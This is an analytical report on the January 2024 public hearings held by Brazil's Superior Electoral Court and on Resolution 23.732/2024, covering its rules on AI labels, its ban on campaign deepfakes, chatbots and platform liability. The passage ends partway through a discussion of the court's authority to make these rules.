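# Brazil's January 2024 public hearings on AI rules for elections

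## How did the hearings work, and who took part?

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE) runs the country's elections, judges disputes over them and writes the detailed rules that candidates must follow. In January 2024 it held three days of public hearings on its draft rules for that October's municipal elections, when voters in more than 5,500 municipalities would choose mayors and city councillors. The draft rules on campaigning were the court's first to cover artificial intelligence (AI).

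The court adopted a revised version on 27 February 2024 as Resolution 23.732/2024. It bans deepfakes in campaigning, meaning synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. It also requires labels on other AI-made material and makes online platforms liable in listed cases if they do not take content down at once. Cármen Lúcia, then the TSE's vice-president, was the rapporteur, the judge who prepares a text for the court's vote.

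### The court's power to make rules

A TSE resolution binds candidates, parties and platforms, but it ranks below statute, and the court can issue one only within limits that Congress has set. The most important are in Article 105 of the Elections Law (Law 9.504/1997), which Cármen Lúcia quoted in her vote, printed with the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024). Under that article:

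- the TSE has until 5 March of an election year to issue its rules, and only resolutions published by that date apply to the election that follows
- it must first hear delegates or representatives of the political parties at a public hearing
- its rules may not restrict rights, or create sanctions different from those in the Elections Law itself.

The resolution also cites Article 57-J of the same law, which directs the court to regulate online campaigning according to the technology in use at the time.

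The court has also limited its own power to change election rules. Its Resolution 23.472/2016 treats the main rules as permanent and allows changes on only six grounds, including a new statute, a shift in case law and the correction of errors. Cármen Lúcia quoted all six but did not say which of them covered AI. The closest is probably the fourth, on better practice and technological development, although it refers to the equipment, materials and services used in elections, and a candidate's video does not easily fit that description.

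The limit on sanctions can also be read in two ways. Article 105 refers to the penalties in "this Law", while the 2016 resolution restates the limit more loosely, referring to electoral legislation. The draft AI rule depended on the looser reading because it cited Article 323 of the Electoral Code, a separate statute, for breaches.

### Why the court acted before Congress

Under the Constitution, new electoral laws cannot take effect if Congress enacts them less than a year before the next election (The Brazilian Report, 2024). The first round was set for 6 October 2024, so Congress's deadline had passed the previous October, but the TSE could still issue regulations.

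Congress had a general AI bill before it. On 22 January, the day before the hearings opened, Correio Braziliense's *IA ganha destaque no debate do Congresso* (2024) reported that the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, who had written the bill, was promising a vote by April so that the law could first apply in the municipal elections. This timetable was optimistic. It is arguable whether a general AI law would have counted as an electoral law, but a Senate vote in April would have come after the court's deadline of 5 March, and the lower house would still have had to vote.

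Strategists were already selling AI courses, tools and services to candidates, according to The Brazilian Report. O Jacaré (2024) counted AI among the most sensitive subjects open for comment, and said one aim of the rules was to stop fabricated images and voices that falsely attribute statements to candidates and election officials.

Whether a court should make these rules was still under debate nearly two years later. A commentator in Correio Braziliense (2025) argued that the TSE has a constitutional and legal basis for regulating AI in elections, including labels and transparency duties for candidates, but that it also faces constitutional limits and had acted mainly because Congress had not. That seems a fair account of 2024, when the court had the power to regulate, a deadline to meet and no AI statute to apply.

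### From notice to vote

Before the public process began, the TSE's president, Alexandre de Moraes, issued an order in 2023 assigning the 2024 rules to Cármen Lúcia. In a second order, he set up a working group from her office, his own secretariat and the court's technical departments. The public process began with a notice in the court's official gazette, the *Diário da Justiça Eletrônico do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral* (2023), which set the schedule up to the hearings.

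| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2023 | The TSE publishes the notice of the hearings |
| 4 January 2024 | Drafts due on the TSE's website; the online form for proposals opens |
| 19 January | The form closes at 23:59 |
| 22 January | Due date for the list of accepted speakers |
| 23 January | Hearing on opinion polls, auditing and inspection, electoral systems, and the general acts of the electoral process |
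| 24 January | Hearing on candidate registration, the public campaign fund and campaign accounts |
| 25 January | Hearing on campaigning, complaints procedure and electoral offences |
| 27 February | The court votes |
| 4 March | The resolution on campaigning appears in the gazette |

The AI rules were part of the draft on campaigning, which was discussed on the third day of the hearings alongside two other drafts. The final rules were published on 4 March, one day before the deadline.

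The ten subjects in the notice had become twelve draft resolutions by the time of the vote. The two additions were the electoral calendar and a timetable for the voter register. Cármen Lúcia's slides for the voting session, the TSE's *Instruções para as Eleições 2024* (2024), list eight amended resolutions, three written only for 2024, and a new permanent resolution on electoral offences.

Any person or institution, public or private, could send a proposal. Parties, regional electoral courts, and professional and academic associations all had to use the same electronic form and meet the same deadline. Article 105 only requires the TSE to hear the parties, so the court consulted much more widely than the law required. The notice contained only one rule specifically for parties, which gave preference to the national leadership's representative when several bodies of the same party asked to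 speak.

Anyone who wanted to speak had to submit a written proposal and ask to speak on the same form. The court would choose speakers based on the relevance of their proposals and the time available. Each speaker had five minutes, with no extension, and could take part in person or by video link. The court said it would stream the sessions on its YouTube channel.

The TSE expected each hearing to last up to two hours, though it could extend them. At five minutes each, at most 24 people could speak in that time, and fewer if there were opening remarks. The 25 January hearing also had to cover three drafts. The rapporteur's later vote recorded 397 proposals on campaigning alone, including some from the court's own judges and from experts. Even if the session ran well over time, most contributors must have taken part only in writing.

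### Who took part

The first day is the best documented. Cármen Lúcia chaired it, and Band Amazonas (2024) named the others on the opening panel:

- Alexandre Espinosa, the deputy prosecutor-general for elections
- José Múcio, the defence minister, and Cida Gonçalves, the minister for women
- the TSE judges Isabel Gallotti, André Ramos Tavares and Edilene Lobo
- Andrei Passos Rodrigues, the head of the federal police
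- Sidney Sá das Neves, for the federal council of the Brazilian Bar Association.

Espinosa told the hearing that the electoral prosecution service had submitted suggestions on the drafts, and that political violence against women would be one of its priorities. Speakers from public institutions, private organisations, parties, universities and civil society followed the panel and proposed better wording, different deadlines and more detail in the rules. AI was not on the agenda that day, and none of the remarks that Band Amazonas reported concerned it.

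The list of speakers for 25 January is incomplete. The federal prosecution service was to send a member to each of the three hearings, and Cármen Lúcia was due to lead that day's session. Her report to the court confirms that the hearing on campaigning took place that day and that the court heard suggestions, but it names no one. It is unclear which parties spoke, whether any platform or broadcaster did, or what any named speaker said about AI, deepfakes or platform liability.

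The court's list of accepted speakers and its video of the session are the sources for how the hearings worked and who took part. For the equivalent hearing before the 2022 elections, the court also produced a written transcript, *Auto de transcrição da audiência pública sobre as minutas de propaganda*.

Some of the organisations that wrote to the court have published their submissions. IRIS, an internet research institute in Belo Horizonte, published its response to the campaigning draft as *Fortalecendo mecanismos e comunicações digitais para uma eleição democrática*. In it, Rocillo and Gomes (2024) concentrated on boosting, which means paying a platform to show content to more people. They wanted the buyer, rather than the platform, to declare who was paying, how much, and whether AI had altered the images or sound, arguing that platforms would otherwise have to monitor everything that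 circulates online. Atoji (2024), for the transparency group Transparência Brasil, published suggestions on the draft on electoral offences, another of the subjects for 25 January. These documents do not show whether either group spoke, because submitting a written proposal only gave them the right to ask for five minutes, which the court could refuse.

Congresso em Foco's *Alexandre de Moraes defende punição a big techs por conteúdos falsos* (2024) reports a speech that Moraes, the court's president, gave on 1 February at the opening of the electoral courts' year, a week after the last hearing. He called for the punishment of large technology companies over false content that influences votes, and supported regulating social networks, private messaging services and AI. The speech was not part of the hearings, but it shows his position on platforms before he voted.

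Seven judges voted on 27 February: Moraes, Cármen Lúcia, Nunes Marques, Raul Araújo, Isabel Gallotti, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and André Ramos Tavares. A majority approved the resolution on campaigning. The only recorded dissent, a partial one by Azevedo Marques, concerned a ban on candidates paying search engines to show their material to people who search for an opponent's name. No judge is recorded as voting against the AI rules.

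### How to read the table of contributions

Little is on record from the session itself, so the fullest evidence of what people asked for is the TSE's *Análise de Contribuições* (2024), which the court released with the resolution. It is a table that lists the draft text, the proposals received on it, and the rapporteur's decision to accept (*acatar*), accept in part (*acatar parcialmente*) or reject (*não acatar*) each one.

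In her vote, Cármen Lúcia counted 58 proposals for the whole draft on campaigning as used, 96 as accepted in part and 243, or roughly three in five, as not used. These figures are a poor measure of how the public's proposals fared, because the 96 include an unspecified number from the TSE's own judges and from specialists in digital technology.

The verdicts need some care as well.

**Accept** means that the court took up a proposal's idea, but not necessarily its wording, according to the vote. Draft Article 9 allowed the findings of fact-checking agencies to be used as a standard for judging whether someone had breached a duty of care. One accepted proposal specified that the duty fell on candidates, parties and their alliances. Another added that links to the agencies were on the TSE's website, and called the duty one of diligence. The final Article 9 includes elements of both proposals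 in different wording.

A proposal marked **accept in part** may closely match the final rule or only faintly resemble it. Draft Article 3-C applied the transparency and AI-notice rules to political content published before the official campaign, and contributors evidently thought it unclear who had to comply. Six of the 15 entries on that article are marked as accepted in part, and all six try to clarify this, variously naming the advertiser, the person who published the content, the user who spread it, its producers, or parties and candidates. The final Article 3-C puts the duty on those who create and distribute the content and on platforms, each as far as the rules apply to them. None of the six entries had asked for platforms to be included.

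**Reject** (*não acatar*) sometimes records no disagreement. Cármen Lúcia explained that some proposals in this group repeated what the draft already contained. The table has an example under draft Article 3-B, where a contributor had sent back the court's own wording. Others contain no proposed text because the contributor pasted the reasons for a change into the space for the change itself. For the rest, the vote lists only general grounds: conflict with the Constitution, statute or case law, no technical improvement, or a poor fit with the purpose of the rules. It does not match these grounds to individual proposals, so readers usually cannot tell whether the court rejected an idea because it thought it was unlawful or because it did not find it useful.

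In the table's first two columns, *sem correspondente* ("no counterpart") marks a proposal for something the draft did not contain, and *exclusão de dispositivo* marks a request to delete a provision. Four requests to delete the fact-checking paragraph appear in a row, each with its own rejection. The court also split some long proposals and judged the parts under different articles. One contributor could therefore account for several entries, and the number of entries does not show how many people held a view.

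The table also leaves out the contributors' reasons, although the form evidently asked for them. Its entries don't include names either, at least up to the start of draft Article 9-B, the main rule on AI labels. Readers can match a proposal to its author only if the author has published it, and even then the match may be uncertain. For example, Rocillo and Gomes asked the court to delete draft Article 3-C. They thought the category "political-electoral content" was too vague, and feared that the duty would most burden people with no lawyer or marketing adviser. They also thought monitoring every user who posts about politics was unworkable, and wanted the rule limited to boosted content. The table lists one request to delete that article, probably theirs, and marks it as rejected.

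## How did a labelling rule become a ban on deepfakes?

The draft that the TSE put out for comment in January 2024 dealt with AI in campaigning mainly by requiring disclosure. Campaigns could use fabricated or manipulated images and sound as long as they told voters. The final text keeps the labels but also bans synthetic audio and video of people, even with a label and the person's consent.

### What the draft allowed

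The main rule was draft Article 9-B, which appears in the TSE's table of contributions. It covered any campaign material that used digital technology, including AI, to create, replace, omit, merge or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed. The material had to carry an explicit and prominent notice that the content was fabricated or manipulated, and state which technology the campaign had used.

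The table does not print the next two paragraphs of the draft article, but several contributors sent them back with small changes, so their content is clear:

- §1 exempted adjustments that only improved the quality of an image or sound.
- §2 banned fabricated or manipulated content about facts known to be untrue, or taken seriously out of context, if it could harm the balance of the contest or the integrity of the electoral process. A label did not make this content lawful.

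Draft Article 10 §1-A overlapped with the second of these. Brazilian law already prohibited advertising that artificially creates mental or emotional states in the public. The draft extended that prohibition to using technological tools to doctor or fabricate media intended to spread false beliefs about candidates or the election.

A campaign that left out the notice faced penalties under Article 323 §1 of the Electoral Code. Article 323 makes it a crime to knowingly spread untrue claims about parties or candidates, and §1 applies the same penalties to anyone who produces, offers or sells video with untrue content about them. This provision fit a labelling rule poorly, because a campaign could break the rule with an accurate but unlabelled animation.

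### What contributors asked for

Cármen Lúcia, the rapporteur, accepted a proposal to narrow the labelling rule from all digital manipulation to synthetic multimedia content generated with AI. She also accepted three proposals to put the notice at the start of the material, one of which added that the notice should suit the format of the medium. She accepted two more on who had to provide the notice, one naming the user and the other naming candidates, parties and their alliances.

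Several proposals succeeded in part. One contributor wanted the notice to be accessible and to explain the purpose of the manipulation, but the final text required only that it be accessible. Another wanted to replace the reference to Article 323 with immediate removal of the content. A third wanted to require a label only for content that spread claims its user knew to be false. The labelling rule would then have added little, since §2 already banned most such content.

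Contributors evidently worried that the draft would require labels on ordinary design work. The rapporteur partly accepted two proposals, one to exempt decorative elements unrelated to the message and the other to exempt montages too obvious to confuse anyone. She rejected a more technical proposal that listed permitted corrections, such as noise reduction and adjustments to colour, brightness and sharpness.

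The proposals on deepfakes ranged from allowing them to banning them. The rapporteur rejected one that would have allowed deepfakes in campaign advertising with a prominent warning at the start.

Other proposals would have required consent. One, accepted in part, would have banned using the image or voice of anyone, living or dead, who had not expressly authorised both the appearance and the content. The rapporteur rejected two others, including one that would have required authorisation from candidates, parties and any voters shown.

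The proposal at the other end was to ban tools that synthesise human images or sounds in any form of audio and video advertising. It used the term "deep fake" and made no exception for consent. The rapporteur accepted it, and it is the closest match in the table to the ban the court adopted.

She rejected some calls for a stricter rule. One was for a ban on all AI editing beyond quality fixes, and another was for a ban on using AI for negative campaigning and for microtargeting against opponents. She partly accepted a longer proposal that also included a ban on AI in negative campaigning, but the part she took up was probably its opening ban on realistic synthetic human features.

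**Impact assessments.** The most demanding proposal would have classed all campaign use of fabricated or manipulated content as a high-risk activity. Before using it, a campaign would have had to:

- assess the risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and say how it would reduce them
- take account of the best industry practice, including independent evaluators and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail)
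- send the assessment to the TSE at least 90 days before the electoral period began
- make any changes that the court ordered within 30 days, or lose the right to run the advertising.

The rapporteur rejected both articles that set this out. They would have applied to a council candidate with one AI-made poster as well as to a large mayoral campaign, and the court would have had to review the results from all over the country.

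The nearest equivalent in the final text is Article 33-D, which concerns personal data. It lets the electoral courts ask some campaigns for a data-protection impact report. In municipal elections, the courts can ask only candidates for mayor of a state capital. The campaign must also be processing data on at least 10% of the electorate and using sensitive data or new technology to profile voters for targeted messages.

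The rapporteur accepted two proposed definitions of AI and one of synthetic content. Both AI definitions referred to systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The final definition of AI adds the production of synthetic content, the subject of most of the new rules. In *Construindo Consensos*, a technical note from a research laboratory in Brasília, Caballero, Ammon and colleagues (2024) compared the final definition with those used elsewhere and thought it drew heavily on the European Union's AI Act.

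### What the court adopted

The final text, published in the TSE's *Diário da Justiça Eletrônico* (2024), splits draft Article 9-B in two. The final Article 9-B covers labels and chatbots, while Article 9-C covers content that campaigns may not use at all.

#### Labels and chatbots

Whoever is responsible for the advertising must disclose the use of AI-generated content in an explicit, prominent and accessible way, and name the technology. The form of the notice depends on the medium:

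- audio must open with it
- still images need a label, which the text equates with a watermark, and a mention in the audio description
- video must follow both of these rules
- printed material needs a notice on each page or side that uses AI-generated content.

Campaigns do not have to label quality adjustments, or logos, short title sequences and other graphic elements of their visual identity. Customary marketing techniques are also exempt, such as a montage that makes candidates and supporters appear to be in the same photograph. A campaign can therefore show a council candidate beside the party's candidate for mayor without telling voters that the picture is a montage.

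Campaigns may use chatbots, avatars and other synthetic content to communicate with people if they disclose it, but they may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

The labelling duty is narrower than in the draft because it no longer covers digital manipulation done without AI. The TSE widened it slightly in March 2026 by amending the text to refer to AI "or equivalent technology".

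#### Banned content

The opening paragraph of the final Article 9-C keeps the draft's ban on misleading fabrications, but it changes "known to be untrue" to "notoriously untrue" and no longer requires other facts to be *seriously* out of context. The ban still covers only content that could harm the balance of the election or the integrity of the electoral process. The rapporteur had rejected all five proposals to reword this paragraph, so the changes must have come from another source.

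The final Article 10 §1-A is close to the draft, but it covers facts taken badly out of context as well as false claims. It also protects the "electoral process" rather than only the contest, so it covers fabrications about matters such as voting and counting. An accepted proposal had asked for both changes.

Article 9-C, §1, of the final rules bans any use of a deepfake to harm or favour a candidacy, whether the audio or video is generated from scratch or digitally manipulated.

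The ban applies "even with authorisation", and the paragraph does not require the content to be false, deceptive or capable of causing harm. Cármen Lúcia described the ban as absolute in her slides for the vote, which the TSE published.

The ban does not cover still images or text. An AI-made photograph of a candidate embracing a rival needs a label, and is unlawful only if it falls under one of the bans on false or misleading content. But the deepfake ban is wider than the labelling rule in one way, because it covers content digitally manipulated by any means. The accepted proposal to limit the rule to AI affected only the labels.

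The two articles are also hard to reconcile on avatars. Final Article 9-B allows a labelled avatar that does not pose as a real person. But an avatar that speaks or moves is arguably synthetic audio or video of a fictional person, and final Article 9-C bans such content when it favours a candidacy.

#### Penalties

The platform must immediately remove content that lacks the required label or suspend a prohibited chatbot, either on its own initiative or on a court's order. The authorities may also investigate whether the campaign has committed the more serious breaches in Article 9-C of the final text.

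Under §2, a deepfake or a banned fabrication counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and the candidate loses their registration or, after the election, their office. The authorities must also investigate liability under Article 323 §1 of the Electoral Code. Article 9-H of the final text allows a fine under the Elections Law even if the content has been removed.

The court may not create new sanctions by resolution, and formally it did not, because Complementary Law 64/1990 already allowed courts to remove candidates for abuse. But the court added that every prohibited deepfake amounts to abuse, whatever its reach or effect.

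None of the proposals on draft Article 9-B included this penalty. Contributors had suggested fines, removal or prosecution instead. A rejected proposal on draft Article 3-C, about political content before the official campaign, would at most have allowed legal action over abuse of power. The penalty probably came from the court's judges, its staff or the experts it consulted, but the TSE's record of the vote does not identify a source.

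### Where the verdicts mislead

Someone who read only the verdicts would get several of the final rules wrong.

| Proposal | Verdict | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Allow campaigns to identify manipulated content with a watermark or another method | Reject | Still images and video need a label or watermark |
| Set separate notices for radio, television, print and internet video | Reject | Separate rules for audio, still images, video and print |
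| Limit candidates' chatbots and avatars to pre-programmed questions and answers | Accept | No such limit, but no simulated conversation with a real person |
| Ban the use of a person's image or voice without authorisation | Accept in part | The deepfake ban applies with or without authorisation |
| Remove synthetic content that reflects badly on the electoral courts, without waiting for a request | Accept | No such rule in final Article 9-B or 9-C |

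The rejected proposal on separate notices would have put the radio and television warnings at the end of the advertisement. The rapporteur had accepted three proposals that put the notice at the start, so she may have objected to the placement rather than to different rules for different media.

The watermark is harder to explain. She also rejected a definition of it as embedded information that is normally difficult to remove, so the final text uses the word without defining it. Since the notice must be explicit and prominent, the court presumably had a visible mark in mind, and an invisible one would not be enough.

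The accepted proposal would also have banned chatbots that stand in for a candidate using text from a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT. The final rule lets a campaign run a chatbot that uses such a model if the campaign labels it and presents it as an assistant. But the final rule is stricter about impersonation. The proposal would have allowed an avatar of the candidate to give scripted answers, which the final rule appears to prohibit as a simulation.

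The contributor who made the proposal on authorisation wanted permission to make the use lawful. Like the proposal, the court's final text refers to living and dead people, but it expressly bans the use even with permission.

### One clip under both texts

**Example – A labelled endorsement in a cloned voice**

A popular singer supports a candidate for mayor but has no time to record a message. She lets the campaign clone her voice and approves the script. The campaign releases a short audio clip that opens with a notice saying AI generated the voice and naming the software.

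The clip would probably have been lawful under the draft. Its notice meets the requirements of draft Article 9-B. The singer really supports the candidate, so the clip does not spread a false fact, and neither §2 nor draft Article 10 §1-A applies.

*Under the final text*, the label is still correct, but the clip is a deepfake because it is synthetic audio that recreates a living person's voice to favour a candidate. That person's consent is irrelevant. The campaign could have to remove the clip and pay a fine, and the candidate could lose their registration or office. The label would help prove the breach, because in it the campaign states that the voice is synthetic. It is less clear that anyone has committed a crime under Article 323 §1, since the content is true.

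The campaign could deliver the same message in other ways. The singer could record it herself, and the campaign could clean up the sound without having to label the recording. The campaign could also print her words beside a labelled AI-made portrait of her, because the deepfake ban does not cover still images.

### Was a total ban justified?

Most of the published arguments for the ban concern deception. Caballero and colleagues describe deepfakes as false but realistic content that can show candidates doing or saying things that never happened. They say campaigns can use deepfakes to defame opponents and manipulate debate, and they cite research finding that this material makes citizens uncertain and damages the information elections depend on. *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, an article in a journal of Rio de Janeiro's regional electoral court, also stresses how accurately the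 technology can imitate anyone's image or voice.

These are good reasons to ban deceptive clips, but the draft already banned seriously misleading ones. The reasons do not explain why a truthful clip, with a label and the person's consent, should also be unlawful, and Cármen Lúcia does not explain it in her vote either.

The court could have given practical reasons for the ban. A notice at the start of a recording is easy to cut off before forwarding it, and people who receive the shortened clip will not know it had one. A total ban is also easier to apply in a campaign that lasts only a few weeks. A judge must establish that the voice or image is synthetic and that the clip helps or harms a candidate, but does not have to decide whether the message is true, whether consent was valid or how much damage the clip might do.

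That second point has some force, given the criticism of the resolution's other tests. Instituto Sivis' *Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo*, a technical note, lists the subjectivity of identifying disinformation among the resolution's main weaknesses. The ban on "notoriously untrue" content has this problem, which the deepfake ban largely avoids.

The note also says there was too little public debate. This seems harsh for the process as a whole, since anyone could send a proposal. It is a fairer criticism of the deepfake rule, because the draft that people commented on contained neither the total ban nor the loss of office.

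The main objection to the ban is that it covers material that deceives nobody, including obvious satire. A crude video of a mayor singing about potholes alters the image and voice of a living person and may be meant to harm the mayor's candidacy. The final Article 9-C has no exception for parody, even when the joke is plain to everyone. In another article from the Rio court's journal, Franco and Fatel ask whether regulating AI in elections obstructs free expression or protects democracy.

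Read literally, the ban also covers harmless uses, such as a cartoon mascot with a synthetic voice or a translation of a candidate's speech in the candidate's own cloned voice. One contributor had asked the court to let campaigns use avatars for the sign-language interpretation that television advertising must include. The rapporteur rejected this, listing it in the table among proposals that were outside the scope of the draft and not well enough supported.

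The court could have adopted a narrower ban. The proposal to exempt obvious montages, which she accepted in part for labelling, would have excused content that creates no uncertainty or confusion. Applying the same test to deepfakes would have required judges to decide case by case what voters were likely to believe. The total ban is easiest to defend for realistic imitations of real people, which voters have little chance of detecting, and hardest to defend for fictional characters and open parody. Because the text doesn't distinguish between these cases, judges had to decide whether a clip must be convincing or harmful to count as a deepfake.

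## What was proposed on platform liability, and what did the court adopt?

The draft rules required platforms (social networks, search engines and messaging services) to act against some unlawful content but did not make them liable for it. The final rules make these platforms, which Brazilian law calls internet application providers, jointly liable in five cases, including AI-made content without the required label.

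### What the draft required

Draft Article 9-B, §3 applied to the misleading fabrications banned by §2, but only if someone had paid to boost them. After "notification" that the content was unlawful, the platform had to investigate and make it unavailable. The paragraph did not specify who had to send the notification or how quickly the platform had to act.

**Draft Article 9-C** was broader, requiring platforms that carried electoral content to adopt and publish measures to prevent or reduce the circulation of unlawful content that affected the integrity of elections. The measures had to include an effective way to notify the platform, a complaints channel, and corrective and preventive action.

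The TSE's table of contributions does not include the text of draft Article 9-C, but many contributors sent the article back with small changes. Some of their versions call the obligation a *responsabilidade* and others a *dever* (duty), an important difference because *responsabilidade* can also mean liability. The draft probably used *responsabilidade*, because one contributor returned the article with that word and changed nothing except to add two paragraphs. The final text uses *dever*.

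Three more provisions concerned paid content:

- Draft Article 3-B required platforms that sold boosting to keep transparency tools showing the advertising, the amounts and who paid.
- Draft Article 29, §11, required them to switch off boosted campaign advertising from 48 hours before the election until 24 hours after it.
- Draft Article 29, §12, barred them from selling boosting for false or seriously misleading content that affected electoral integrity.

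The draft kept Article 32 of the existing resolution on campaigning, under which a platform faces penalties if it fails to act on a specific court decision by the court's deadline.

### The dispute over "notification"

Article 32 follows the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law. Article 19 of that law, as written, generally made platforms liable for users' posts only after they disobeyed a court order. "Notification" in the draft could have meant such an order or a complaint from a voter or rival campaign. If a complaint were enough, the platform would have to decide whether the content was unlawful before a judge had seen it.

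| Change proposed to draft Article 9-B, §3 | Entries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Require a judicial order, decision or notice | 9 | All rejected |
| Refer to existing rules that require a court order | 3 | All rejected |
| Require a notice from the electoral courts, notice of a decision, or a formal notice from a competent authority | 3 | All rejected |
| Set a deadline of two or 24 hours, without naming a court | 4 | One accepted in part, three rejected |
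| Take content down first and investigate afterwards | 1 | Accepted |
| Cover content that nobody had boosted, and drop the investigation | 1 | Accepted |

One request in the first row was part of a longer proposal to restrict AI editing. Some of the other entries are almost identical, so the 15 requests in the first three rows may come from fewer than 15 independent contributors.

Cármen Lúcia, the rapporteur, rejected every proposal to make platforms wait for a court order before acting, and accepted the two changes that required them to act sooner and broadened their duty.

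### Other proposals on platforms

The rapporteur rejected two proposals to limit draft Article 9-C to "reasonable and proportionate" measures against *manifestly* unlawful content, within the technical limits of each service. One of them asked first for the whole article to be deleted. She also rejected a separate request for deletion and a proposal to require only "best efforts".

She accepted part of a longer proposal, which also asked that measures be proportionate and reasonable and respect platforms' business models. The final text includes little of this, although it requires platforms to take "effective and proportionate" measures against the risks they identify.

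Contributors also tried to move the duties on paid content from platforms to advertisers, mostly meaning candidates, parties or whoever bought the advertising. They proposed this in six entries on the switch-off rule and six on the ban on selling boosting, and she rejected all 12. A platform is well placed to switch off an advertisement because it controls whether the advertisement runs, but it is less well placed to know whether the content is false.

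She accepted a proposal that platforms should adapt their terms of use, and another that they should report how much content they had acted against and by what criteria. But she also rejected several proposals for stricter duties:

- collecting biometric data to identify every user
- labelling manipulated posts themselves
- publishing impact reports on how campaigns used AI and social networks
- warning voters in advance about common false claims.

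One contributor proposed a recommendation that algorithms not over-expose candidates. The court accepted the proposal in part but went further in the final Article 28, §1-A, which requires platforms to exclude candidates' registered channels and profiles, and the posts on them, from their recommendations, except for lawful boosting.

### The duty of care in final Article 9-D

The final Article 9-D, published in the TSE's gazette, replaces both draft provisions on unlawful content. It covers notoriously false claims, and facts taken severely out of context, that could affect the integrity of the electoral process. A false story about a candidate's private life would not necessarily be covered.

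Platforms that carry political content must have suitable terms of use, complaints channels and corrective measures, and must improve their recommendation systems. In an election year they must also assess how their services affect the integrity of the election and reduce the risks they find, including political violence against women. The article does not expressly require them to publish the assessment or send it to the court.

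If a platform detects unlawful content of this kind, or a user reports it, the platform must:

1. immediately stop any boosting and monetisation of the content, and access to it
2. investigate what happened and which accounts were involved
3. prevent the content from circulating again, if necessary by withdrawing boosting or monetisation services.

Under paragraph 4, these duties "do not depend" on notice from a judge, which settles the dispute over notification. They come from the platform's social function and its duty of care, meaning its obligation to prevent or reduce unlawful use of its service.

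If someone paid to boost false content, the electoral courts may also order the platform to boost a correction on the same scale, free of charge. The rapporteur had rejected two proposals for corrections with twice the reach.

IDP's research report *Integridade da Informação nas Eleições e Plataformas Digitais* (2026) describes the final Article 9-D as a system of positive duties built around prevention, mitigation and transparency. This fairly describes its structure, but the article contains no penalty of its own.

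### The five cases in final Article 9-E

The liability rule is in the next article. During the electoral period, platforms are jointly liable, under civil and administrative law, if they do not immediately take down content and accounts in cases involving:

- acts or information that amount to listed crimes against democracy, such as an attempted coup
- notoriously untrue or seriously misleading facts that affect the integrity of the electoral process, including voting and counting
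- serious and immediate threats of violence, or incitement to violence, against electoral judges, prosecutors and staff, or against court buildings
- hate speech, including racism, homophobia, and Nazi or fascist ideology
- content fabricated or manipulated with digital technology, including AI, that breaks the labelling rules.

Joint liability means that a claimant can pursue the platform as well as the person who posted the content.

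Final Article 9-E does not state when "immediately" begins. It could mean from posting, which would require platforms to check everything, or from when the platform detects the content or receives a report, as in final Article 9-D. The second reading is more workable, but nothing in Article 9-E requires it.

The fifth case also leaves a gap because it covers breaches of the labelling rules but does not mention the deepfake ban. A candidate could lose their office over a correctly labelled clip of a singer's cloned voice, yet the platform would not be liable under this case for leaving the clip online.

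**Example – A reported clip without a label**

A ceiling collapses in an empty ward of a city hospital, and nobody films it. A candidate for mayor posts a realistic AI-generated video of the damage. The video shows no people and has no AI label, and the candidate doesn't pay to promote it. A voter reports the video to the platform, which leaves it online.

*Under the draft*, the campaign has broken the labelling rule, but the platform has no clear duty to remove the video. Draft Article 9-B, §3, covers only boosted content that is false or seriously misleading. Draft Article 9-C requires a complaints channel, which the voter has used, but does not require a particular response. The platform can wait for a court decision.

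Under Article 9-B, §4 of the final text, the platform must remove the video immediately, without waiting for a court. If it does not, and the electoral period has begun, it is jointly liable under the fifth case, even though the ceiling really fell in. The duty in final Article 9-D to act on users' reports does not cover this video, because the event is true, but the report makes it harder for the platform to argue that it did not know.

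Platforms may struggle to tell an AI-made video from a real recording. A platform risks liability if it leaves the AI-made video online, but the resolution sets no penalty for removing a genuine one by mistake, so a cautious platform would remove both. Two years later, IRIS (2026) asked the court to align its rules with due process in content moderation and to balance platforms' obligations.

### Where did final Article 9-E come from?

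The public never had a written version of final Article 9-E to comment on. The table contains no draft text for it and no matching proposal. The entries go directly from the duties now in final Article 9-D to those in final Article 9-F, which binds electoral judges to the TSE's earlier decisions on identical content.

The table has a note saying that the text on a public repository of those decisions came from the proposals as a whole and from talks with the court's technical staff. It has no such note for the liability rule.

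The proposals closest to the final rule all failed. One would have denied platforms the protection of Article 32 and made them liable for boosted content that contained political violence or false claims affecting electoral integrity. The rapporteur rejected it, and the table lists it as outside the scope of the draft. Yet it was narrower than the final rule, which also covers unboosted posts. Another would have held platforms responsible if they failed to stop false claims that appeared on a list kept by the TSE. A third would have defined unlawful content to include hate speech and required its immediate removal.

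In her vote, Cármen Lúcia lists the liability rule among the main changes but does not say who suggested it. The rule probably came from the court's judges, its staff or the experts it consulted, as did the loss of office for deepfakes. Moraes's speech of 1 February is consistent with the rule but does not show that he wrote it. A speaker may also have suggested something similar at the hearing on 25 January.

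The lack of consultation matters more here than for most late changes. Fifteen entries had asked for a court order or something close to it, even though the proposed paragraph only required platforms to investigate and remove boosted content. The contributors had no chance to comment on a rule that made platforms liable for ordinary posts.

### Could the court do this by resolution?

The main objection to the final Article 9-E is that it contradicts Article 19 of the Marco Civil, which ranks above it. Congress had made a court order the general condition for platform liability, and the TSE removed that condition for five kinds of content.

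The Elections Law poses a more specific problem because its Article 57-B, §4 makes a platform that sells boosting liable for damage caused by boosted content only if it fails to comply with a specific court order. One rejected proposal cited that provision, and two others cited the TSE's own version of it. The court kept Article 32, so the amended resolution contains one rule under which liability depends on a court decision and another under which it does not.

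There are three main replies:

Cármen Lúcia argued that the Constitution gives everyone a duty of care and a social function, and that platforms' obligations follow from these. Her argument supports requiring complaints channels and risk assessments, but it is less persuasive on liability because Congress had already decided when platforms should be liable.

The resolution cites Article 57-J of the Elections Law, which lets the TSE adapt the law's internet provisions to new technology. Article 57-B is one of those provisions, but the power to fill in its details does not obviously include the power to drop its main condition.

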